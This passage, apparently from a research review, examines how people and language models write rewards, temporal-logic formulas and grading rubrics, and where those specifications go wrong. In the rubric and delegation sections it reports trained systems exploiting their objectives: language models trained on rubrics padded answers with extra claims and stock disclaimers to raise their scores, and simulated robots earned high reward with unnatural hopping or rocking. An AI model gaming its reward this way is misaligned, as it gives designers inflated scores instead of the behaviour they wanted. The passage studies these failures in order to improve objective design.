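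Some answers counted as wrong may reflect unclear English rather than a misunderstanding of LTL. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light must be off first. Greenman and colleagues put such answers in a separate category and reworded some of the questions before they tested the researchers. The students also didn't have the software they would normally use to test a formula. Testing would catch some errors, but it would miss those where a designer has the same wrong idea about the system and the formula, because the two would match.

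Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later ran five more surveys on LTL for finite and infinite traces and collected over 3,000 answers. Most of the earlier errors reappeared. Students who knew LTL got 21% to 25% of written formulas wrong, and attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace LTL got 34% wrong, though some were short of time. On an easier survey, students who had only read about LTL in a textbook got 66% wrong.

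The mistake about exactly one red moment came up again, this time from 14 people. Two others wrote G(blue and X(not blue)) for a light that alternates between on and off. They had described one cycle and apparently expected G to repeat it. But G applies at every moment, so the formula requires the light to be both on and off at the second moment. Another formula, G(green) U G(not green), was meant to describe a light that stays on for a while and then goes off for good. It reads well as "always green until always not green", but the first G requires green at every later moment too.

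### A story told to a machine

Another person would probably have understood most of these objectives. They would take praise on the path to mean "right so far", know that the robot holds the suitcase only until putting it down, and understand that "exactly once" rules out earlier flashes. The writers were describing a process or sending a message about it, but the machine adds up rewards or checks a literal condition.

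This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the same people on all three kinds of notation, and some of the errors are easier to correct than others. One class of students who had been taught LTL answered 92% of the questions on an earlier LTL survey correctly, and highlighting facts as they became false seems to have helped people write goals. But the dog trainers kept rewarding the path through ten rounds, even as the dog failed to enter the house. Unfamiliar notation may explain much of the trouble with goals and formulas, while using rewards as comments looks more like a habit.

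These errors often preserve information about what the designer wants. A planner can't achieve a goal that requires the suitcase to be both in the robot's grip and on the floor. But a reward-inference method that allows for goals containing conditions true only partway through the task could infer that the robot should pick up the suitcase and put it down again. Similarly, the dog trainers' rewards identify the right route if the method interprets them as comments.

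Some rewards are meant to be added up rather than read as comments on behaviour. A designer who gives a robot +1 for each parcel it sorts and −20 for each one it breaks may well want the rewards to add up, because ten sorted parcels are better than one. A method that took the +1 to mean only "sorting is right" would lose information about how many sorted parcels the designer thinks justify one breakage. If the best policy under a literal reading of the objective is to circle a garden for ever, or if no plan can achieve the goal, the designer was probably describing the behaviour rather than stating a sum or a final condition.

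## What goes wrong when people write rubrics for language models?

Rubrics avoid some of the trouble with rewards and formulas, because designers write them in ordinary language and the grader understands it. But a clear criterion can still be the wrong one. The faults in published rubrics are also hard to trace to people, because language models now write many of the rubrics used to train other language models.

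Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by level of detail. A *holistic* rubric requires one overall judgment, an *analytic* rubric scores several qualities separately, and an *atomic* rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics are common in training because a grader can check each question on its own.

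### From rubric to reward

In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, a language model writes 16 answers to each question. A grader decides which criteria hold for each answer, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The weight $w_k$ is positive for a good quality and negative for a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that quality or fault in the answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

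Suppose someone asks how to treat a mild headache, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable painkiller | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | No | Yes |
| Contains a medical error | −2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.8** |

If the error is a dangerous dose, the designer would much prefer the short answer, but training favours the long one. The short answer wins only if the penalty for an error is greater than 3, the weight of the advice it leaves out. Without the third criterion, the gap grows from 0.1 to almost 0.4. (An empty answer scores 0.2, because it contains no error.)

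Rewards add up across a rubric's criteria, so including several minor details can outweigh a serious mistake, much as progress outweighed crashes in the driving rewards. They don't build up over time as they did in the Hungry Thirsty task, because each answer is scored only once, when it is finished.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners write pass-or-fail criteria for a language model's output. In the standard task, the model had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. They used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to grade some outputs as good or bad, and checked whether its automatic tests agreed with their grades.

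The participants were caught in a circle. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. As one of them put it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift* and describe two kinds, each of which they saw in five of the nine participants:

- People added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output.
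- People reinterpreted the criteria they already had to fit the model's behaviour. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were.

When people add a criterion, they seem to be recovering something they had omitted, as Bond and colleagues' students did when they recognised objectives on a master list. It is harder to tell why people reinterpret a criterion. The two participants may have realised that "every" was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The later criterion is better evidence of what they wanted in the first case, and the earlier one is in the second.

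Two people could also mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the output. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another wanted Nike in the output without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same test, which checked for the hash sign and so suited only the second.

The grades were also an imperfect record of what people wanted. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

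Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing with more time, since the changes depended on which outputs people saw. Their study was too short to test this, and only three participants went back for a second round of criteria. All nine used the tool's suggestions, seven of them before grading anything. The study therefore shows how people revise a list that a model has started for them, but not what criteria they would write unaided.

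### Learning from outputs or copying them

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing any output from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had sought help with nutrition or maths. Each person wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for breakfast recommendations, then read three models' answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models from 2024 did the same.

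The experts wrote specific criteria from their professional knowledge before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout, and the language models' criteria mostly restated the request.

Reading the answers changed what the dietitians wrote about. They had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6 per dietitian, and criteria about personalising the advice fell from 2.2 to 1.0. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's attention. They ask whether the change is genuine drift or *overfitting*, in which people tailor their criteria too closely to the few answers in front of them.

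The shrinking themes are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. The second count includes only new and revised criteria, and a dietitian who had already covered follow-up questions had little reason to write more about them. The count could therefore fall even if nobody abandoned a criterion.

People's additions are more informative. After reading an answer that began by calling a product a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. This rule closely follows the example, though it may still be a good one. Other additions look more like learning. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets. A maths teacher added that a hint should stop after the first step, whereas a language model given the same answers produced a criterion that required a breakdown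 of the next steps.

Researchers could distinguish learning from anchoring by checking whether people still endorse their new criteria when they read answers from a different model. Szymanski and colleagues did not do this, and they had no comparison group that reviewed its criteria without seeing any answers. But few of Bond and colleagues' students added anything when they only reviewed their lists, so the answers probably prompted most of the new criteria.

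### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues trained language models on medical rubrics. The models' rubric scores improved, but judges working without the rubric mostly preferred the versions from before that training. To find out why, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. *Presence* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight. *Absence* criteria, which ask whether an answer avoids something, such as false statements, made up 8.6%. Almost half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as a sentence explaining why blood becomes diluted in pregnancy.

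Three language models then rated answers from before and after training on a scale from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The score for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because one stock sentence is often enough to satisfy the criterion.

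Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims than other answers to the same question, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. This suggests the model got more facts wrong mainly because it said more. The evidence is correlational, since nobody repeated the training with more weight on absence criteria to see whether the quality would drop.

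These figures describe rubrics that language models wrote. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, explain how they produced them:

1. A model reads the question, a reference answer and some general principles, and proposes criteria.
2. The system pools proposals from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and merges them into one list.
3. A model studies two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional.

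Much of the imbalance may arise because a process that starts from good answers tends to list what those answers contain. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments also had no negative weights, so they addressed faults only through criteria that rewarded avoiding them, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

The physicians who wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, also favoured presence over absence, but less strongly than the language models did. Their criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these criteria in the same way, presence accounted for 76.1% of the weight and absence for 22.5%, a ratio of about 3 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for the language models.

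This imbalance may reflect what physicians want, since a medical answer has to say the right things. But one comparison suggests that their rubrics undervalue some faults. On HealthBench questions with a clear winner, judges using the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while judges without them preferred the original model 57% of the time. The conflict is milder than with the model-written rubrics, where both majorities were larger. The trained model had learned from model-written rubrics in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would do.

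Sometimes the rubric format rules out penalties before physicians write any criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses 30 equally weighted criteria per case and leaves explicit safety penalties to future work. A response that fails one criterion by making a dangerous recommendation therefore loses a thirtieth of the score.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether medical rubrics catch faults. They had one language model answer medical questions and another insert a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, while leaving the rest alone. They graded both versions with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers with clinical training checked a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

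The rubrics, including the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, often gave both versions the same score. They worked best when a criterion checked the fact that was wrong, and less well when the rubric's writer hadn't anticipated the error. In a separate test with model-written rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest questions, the share of ties between a correct answer and a false one rose from 3.6% to 39%.

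A rubric author can write down the right dose but can't list every false or dangerous thing an answer might say. So a reward-inference method should treat a fault's absence from the rubric as only weak evidence that the author would tolerate it.

### How human and model rubrics differ

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared the two kinds of author on the same tasks. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and selected for difficulty, for example by including pairs in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Human annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. Language models then judged which answer was better, with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one:

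| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table scored below the 50% expected from guessing. These low scores reflect how the researchers chose the pairs, and the gain from human rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

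Five automatic methods for writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because people forget many of their own objectives and a model may have included something the annotators missed. But the human criteria were clearly more useful. Gemini-3-Flash judged 75.4% of pairs correctly with just two of them, chosen at random, and 58.0% with a full rubric it had written itself.

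The researchers also scored samples of criteria for how rigid they were and how necessary to the request. Average necessity was similar for models and humans, but 17.9% of the models' criteria were in the lowest necessity category, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. Rigid but unnecessary criteria made up 13.7% of the models' rubrics and 8.4% of the human ones.

One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate instead of guessing. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted code that would translate "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric accepted the request as stated and required particular software that the user hadn't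 asked for.

For the human rubrics, two people worked independently on each task, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria both agreed on and removed any that were subjective or inessential. More than 10.1% of a single author's criteria would probably be unnecessary.

Even the reviewed rubrics had gaps. In one case, two answers about how much water to drink both met every criterion, so the judge made up a criterion to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error in applying the rubric, but the rubric gave the judge no way to decide.

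It is unclear whether people or language models write more rigid rubrics. According to Farrow and colleagues, another study, RIFT, found that human rubrics are reliable but rigid, while synthetic ones are broad but imprecise. Zhang and colleagues found more of the most rigid criteria in rubrics written by models than in those written by people.

### What expert rubric writers guard against

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics at Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Its advice indicates which mistakes experienced rubric writers expect, but it doesn't report how often people make them.

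One mistake is to take a request too literally. Suppose a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Surge AI therefore restates what the user wants, and why, before it writes any criteria.

Another mistake is to split requirements too finely. A standard rule is that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn that following it literally can reward confident wrong answers. For example, a rubric for a meeting invitation might have separate criteria for the day, time, room and topic. An invitation with the wrong day would still get three quarters of the credit, although nobody could use it.

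Splitting also changes the weights. In their instruction-following experiment, the reward was the fraction of criteria that an answer satisfied. A rubric writer who divided one requirement into three criteria would triple its influence without choosing a weight. This resembles the splitting effect in value trees, except that here the formula produces it automatically.

Ambiguous wording also causes problems. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader objected to the phrase "his heart". The rubric's writer had to specify that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonants at the start of words. To find such problems, rubric writers grade an answer by hand and compare their verdict with the grader's. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too.

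Surge AI's rubric writers read several models' answers before writing criteria, because this helps them understand the request. The annotators for *RubricBench* had to write their criteria without seeing the answers, so that the answers couldn't influence them. Szymanski and colleagues' results somewhat support both policies, since people noticed real faults in the answers but also copied features from them.

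Mehta and colleagues trained a small language model on about 900 tasks with expert rubrics. On new tasks, the share of criteria it satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and its scores on two outside tests also improved. The researchers inspected a sample of answers and saw no systematic loss of quality. This result is more encouraging than the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that human authorship of the rubrics explains the difference. The tasks were mostly business writing and scheduling rather than medicine, and the researchers' own inspection is a weaker test than a blind comparison by outside judges.

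### Which faults come from people?

| Fault | Human authors | Language models as authors |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria change after the author sees outputs | Yes, in both Shankar and colleagues and Szymanski and colleagues | Yes, mostly by copying features of the outputs |
| Presence gets far more weight than absence | Yes, about 3 to 1 in HealthBench | Yes, about 10 to 1 in *RubricHub* |
| The rubric misses errors the author didn't anticipate | Yes, in HealthBench | Yes |
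| Criteria are strict but unnecessary | Yes, 8.4% even after review | Yes, 13.7% |
| The wording has more than one reasonable meaning | Yes, in a few examples | Not tested |
| The author takes the request too literally | Mehta and colleagues warn of it but give no rate | Yes, in example cases |
| The author overlooks missing information or an impossible request | Not shown | Yes, in example cases |
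| Training on the rubric makes answers worse overall | Not shown | Yes, in Mahmoud and colleagues |

The evidence on people is less precise here than for rewards and goals, because none of these rubric studies gave people a known target. The studies show that people tend to leave out penalties for faults they haven't yet seen, but they don't show how much weight people would have wanted those penalties to carry.

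## Do revision and design aids remove the errors?

Most designers revise the objective after watching the system or reading its answers, so early errors would matter less if revision usually removed them. But people seem to revise in a lopsided way, and each design aid that researchers have tested helps with only some errors.

### People add more readily than they remove

Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot +1 for each step towards the kitchen, and the robot steps back and forth to collect it. The designer can delete the +1 or add a penalty for stepping away. Without discounting, the penalty works only if it is at least as large as the reward, so the designer has another number to get right. Deleting the +1 avoids having to set a penalty, but the robot may learn more slowly.

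Many designers might not think to delete it. Adams and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, ran eight experiments on how people change things. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes one in which 197 people on a university campus could earn a dollar by stabilising the roof of a Lego structure. The roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Each added piece cost 10 cents, so the cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the pillar. Only 40 of 98 people did so, compared with 60 of the 99 who were told that removing pieces was free.

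Some people in the first group may have doubted that they were allowed to remove anything. But other results suggest that people overlook the option. They missed it more often when they had something else to keep in mind, and less often after practice rounds. Adams told the University of Virginia that people can think of things to remove, but tend to think of additions first and often choose one before looking further.

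Replications have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications, participants in a 2022 study by Fillon and colleagues produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports a weaker effect. In its Lego task, adults favoured addition only if solutions that mixed adding and removing counted as additions, and Swedes removed bricks more often than Americans. However, everyone was told in the instructions that they could remove bricks, much like the reminder that had increased removals in the original experiment.

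None of these studies used a reward function or a rubric, and there seems to be no direct test on either. Designers may do better than the Lego builders because they can see every term on the screen. If they still tend to add terms, some penalties in a finished objective will be patches for earlier ones. For example, a designer could penalize stepping away from the kitchen only because the +1 had caused trouble, not because they dislike such steps.

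### Getting people to list more objectives

Rereading a list does little to complete it, but the internship students added an average of 2.8 objectives when warned that some were missing. Bond and colleagues gave other students the same warning plus a target for how many objectives to add. Students added 3.1 when the target was at least three, 3.9 when it was six, and 4.9 when it was nine.

These figures count the lines that students wrote, and a longer list doesn't always cover more of what a person wants. In another experiment, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing an MBA programme, some of them under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs". The headings raised the average list from 9.2 objectives to 12.7. But when these students saw the master list, they recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed, the same number as students without headings.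 They had apparently described the same wishes in more detail. In a rubric, that extra detail could do harm, because splitting a requirement into several criteria tends to increase its weight.

Headings may be more useful on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then received five headings and a chance to add to their lists. They eventually ticked 21.9 objectives on average. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these and the additions covered another 2.9, so the share they missed fell from 56% to 43%. The study had no comparison group, and Bond and colleagues think part of the gain came from simply having a second chance.

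That improvement makes leaving a feature out only slightly stronger evidence that it doesn't matter. If an omitted feature had a 50% chance of mattering beforehand, the earlier formula now gives it a 30% chance, down from 36%.

Seeing sample objectives seems to make it harder to recall others, so Bond and colleagues advise people to write a list alone, try to double its length, and only then look at a template or other people's lists.

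A longer list of objectives still needs weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for turning a list into a reward function. The designer first asks why each objective matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and then chooses measurable quantities to represent the resulting objectives. Finally, the designer chooses between pairs of imaginary runs, and each choice rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights.

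Such questions could reduce the errors people make about ranges. Someone deciding whether to wait 125 seconds or accept a 50-millilitre spill doesn't have to guess what "the worst spill" means. But the procedure treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights. Shi and Knox offer proofs about how few questions the procedure needs, but no user study.

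### One environment at a time

A penalty has to work in every home the robot enters. Suppose the designer would accept a detour of up to 12 steps to protect the vase. In one home the detour adds 8 steps, so any penalty above 8 produces the right route. In another it adds 20, and the designer would rather let the robot brush past the vase, so any penalty below 20 works. A designer who considered each home separately could choose 30 for the first and 2 for the second. A single reward function for both homes needs a penalty between 8 and 20, and the designer may have to go back and forth between the homes to find it.

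*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tested whether people do better when they write a separate reward function for each environment than when they write one for all the environments at once. A statistical method then treats the separate functions as evidence about one intended reward. Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for routes through five grid worlds, and 60 others did the same for a robot arm near a person and a vase. Everyone designed rewards both ways.

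The researchers measured *regret*, the intended reward that the robot loses by planning with the estimated reward function instead of the true one. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier. Some of the gain could have come from the statistical method, which doesn't take the written numbers literally. But separate design still had lower regret when the researchers also applied a version of that method to the jointly designed rewards.

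Separate design had a smaller advantage in follow-up experiments that varied the difficulty and number of environments, reducing time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. It helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When a grid contained all five, people still had to balance them all at once, and when it contained only two, there was little to balance. The time saving was clear with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

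Writing a separate reward for each environment could prevent one of the errors in the Hungry Thirsty study, where several participants wrote rewards that worked only in easy layouts. Someone would still have to include a hard layout among the environments. The method also can't account for a wet floor if no environment has one.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

People who choose a number for each state often overlook how the numbers add up. Muslimani and colleagues designed a check that works on whole runs, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person with a stake in the task ranks some example runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their return. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

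$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number ordered in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky drive) form six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward function's on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

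The coefficient weights every pair equally, which can be misleading. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, and a reward function that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if that pair is the choice between parking and risking a crash. A designer should look at which pairs disagree as well as at the score.

The eleven practitioners who chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards did so both with and without this check. They always had the expert's ranking, which covered 12 runs, and videos of those runs. A choice was correct if that reward trained the better agent:

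| Further help | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| The coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient alone as with no help, but that difference could be due to chance. It also excludes the time needed to rank the runs. Three of the eleven participants made no mistakes even without help.

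The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, the number of steps without hunger. The same measure determined which agent was better, so the coefficient relied on an almost ideal ranking. A real person might rank runs inconsistently or miss something in the videos. Participants also chose between finished reward functions rather than writing one.

The check can reveal an omission only if the example runs differ in the missing feature. If one robot breaks the vase and another doesn't, the person will rank them differently, but the reward function may not. If no robot goes near the vase, the coefficient can be a perfect 1 even if the reward function omits the vase. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that show clearly different behaviour. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores from 12 such runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

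### Trying a rubric on samples

A rubric writer can look for flaws by using the rubric to grade something. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people write a rubric, have a language model apply it to a text, and then edit the rubric. Six people tried the full process on an advertisement and on a text of their choice, and were satisfied after an average of 1.9 rounds of revision.

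One participant noticed that the criterion for organisation was also affecting grammar, and decided to limit it to structure. This is a small example of revising by removal, and seeing the rubric in use seems to have prompted it. Another said that writing a rubric and immediately using it exposed its flaws "right away", but also found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at once. With no comparison group, we can't tell how many of these flaws the participants would have found by rereading.

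A larger experiment tested feedback on the rubric itself. Thirty-six people each wrote two rubrics, one for advertisements and one for student speeches, while a language model gave feedback on their drafts. One group received general comments. A second group received scores for how well the criteria fitted the task, how distinct the levels were and how descriptive the wording was. A third group received these scores along with explanations and suggested rewrites. The final rubrics scored 78.4 out of 100 in the first group, 79.7 in the second and 86.3 in the third.

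The improvement is hard to interpret because a language model gave the final scores, using the same standards that had guided the revisions. A more general score, also from a language model, favoured the third group too. But that group could adopt a complete suggested rubric with one click, so the model may have written some of what it later graded. Two English tutors checked the model's scores for essays, but not for rubrics. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the higher-scoring rubrics came closer to what their authors wanted.

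Grading samples before training can also miss flaws in a rubric, because ordinary essays aren't written to exploit it, while a model in training gradually learns whatever the rubric rewards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the long answers with extra false claims appeared only after training. A designer would have to grade samples again after training to find such problems.

### Handing the job to a language model

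Language models can now write reward functions. Usually, a model reads a task description and often the simulator's code, then proposes several reward functions. A program trains a robot on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards from these methods typically far outperform human-written ones.

Part of the advantage may come from the number of attempts. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions for the first round. A robot trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while a robot trained with the worst never succeeded. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study each tried about four reward functions in under an hour.

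The researchers also tested 30 possible improvements to the procedure itself, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the robot's policy that earned the most reward during training;
- summarising the feedback for the model;
- ranking reward functions by success at the task;
- showing the model its last four rounds of work.

This is compatible with the finding that models write better rewards than people. But it suggests that researchers' intuitions about how to improve reward design are often wrong, since many of the ideas that made little difference came from the researchers themselves or from published methods.

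Better scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched video clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. They then compared their ratings with the benchmark's scores:

| Type of task | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Simple manipulation, such as pressing a button | 0.78 |
| Basic simulated movement | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.36 |
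| Controlling a humanoid robot | 0.26 |

The low correlations may be due to mistakes by the raters rather than errors in the scores, because some of what mattered, such as the force on a patient's arm, was hard to see in a video.

For the humanoid robot, though, the benchmark's own reward was clearly part of the problem. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and they may have been biased because they helped run the study. But the researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand that earned similar rewards. One hopped facing backwards, and the other rocked in place, which few people would call walking.

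Even with delegation, people therefore still have to describe the task and decide how to measure success, and a capable search will exploit whatever they leave out. Some task descriptions contained errors, and in some clips the camera angle hid the outcome. A vision model graded those clips anyway, and people discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips themselves.

Language models may also share the human tendency to add. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked people and two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to make patterns symmetrical and summarise texts. Both groups favoured addition, the models more strongly. When removing was the more efficient solution, people added less often but GPT-4 added more often. Newer models may behave differently, and nobody in this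 study revised an objective. Still, two participants in Bai and colleagues' experiments complained that the AI's revisions kept getting longer, and one had to shorten them again.

### Which errors remain?

Omissions are the hardest errors to remove. A warning and a second attempt recover some missing objectives, but the other aids work only if an environment, run or sample includes the missing feature. Errors in how rewards add up should be easier to catch, because ranking whole runs can expose them before any training. Separate rewards make it easier to find weights that suit several layouts, and samples can reveal a criterion that is too broad. Language models can do much of the tuning, but they depend on the description and measure of success that people give them.

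There is little evidence that any of these aids brings people's weights closer to what they privately want. The study of separate rewards showed participants the correct path, the alignment study calculated the correct ranking, and the rubric experiment scored how well people had written their criteria. Bond and colleagues let people pursue their own objectives but did not ask them to turn those objectives into instructions for a machine.

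## How do reward-inference methods represent the person who wrote the objective?

A reward-inference method can correct only the mistakes that its model of the designer allows for. The standard model for written rewards, inverse reward design, assumes that people write rewards that work well in the situations they had in mind. Later methods change the assumptions about what the designer considered or believed about the robot's world, or change how they use the written reward.

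### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward that works on both, but the robot then encounters lava. Her tests contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way in them whatever penalty she gave it. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

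The method turns this idea into probabilities in four steps:

1. List the features of a run, such as its number of steps, as $\phi$. The intended objective gives them weights $w^*$, so a run is worth $w^{*\top}\phi$.
2. Work out how a robot would behave in the training environment $\tilde M$ if it optimised the written weights $\tilde w$. Call the average features of that behaviour $\tilde\phi$.
3. Assume that designers are more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour they value:

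$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

4. Use Bayes' rule to get a distribution over intended objectives, where $P(w^*)$ is how likely each one seemed beforehand:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The number $\beta$ is the designer's assumed skill. At $\beta = 0$ they write rewards at random, and at high values they almost always write one of the best.

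Suppose the designer of the coffee robot writes a reward for speed alone. Before counting the vase, the short route is worth 20 and the long route 12. The designer either doesn't care about the vase or would want a penalty of 12 for brushing past it, and both seem equally likely beforehand. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that $\beta = 0.5$ and that the designer could have written only two rewards, one for speed alone and one with a large vase penalty.

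| Training hall | Chance of writing speed alone if the vase doesn't matter | The same if it matters | Chance that it matters, given what they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vase | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Vase on the short route | 98% | 12% | 11% |

When the hall has no vase, the robot takes the short route under both rewards, so the designer's choice between them is no evidence of whether they care about vases. If there is a vase, a designer who cared about it would probably have written the other reward.

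*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead assumes that, given what the designer wants, the written reward is independent of the agent's environment. The rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study that worked only in easy layouts fit inverse reward design better than this assumption.

### The normalising constant

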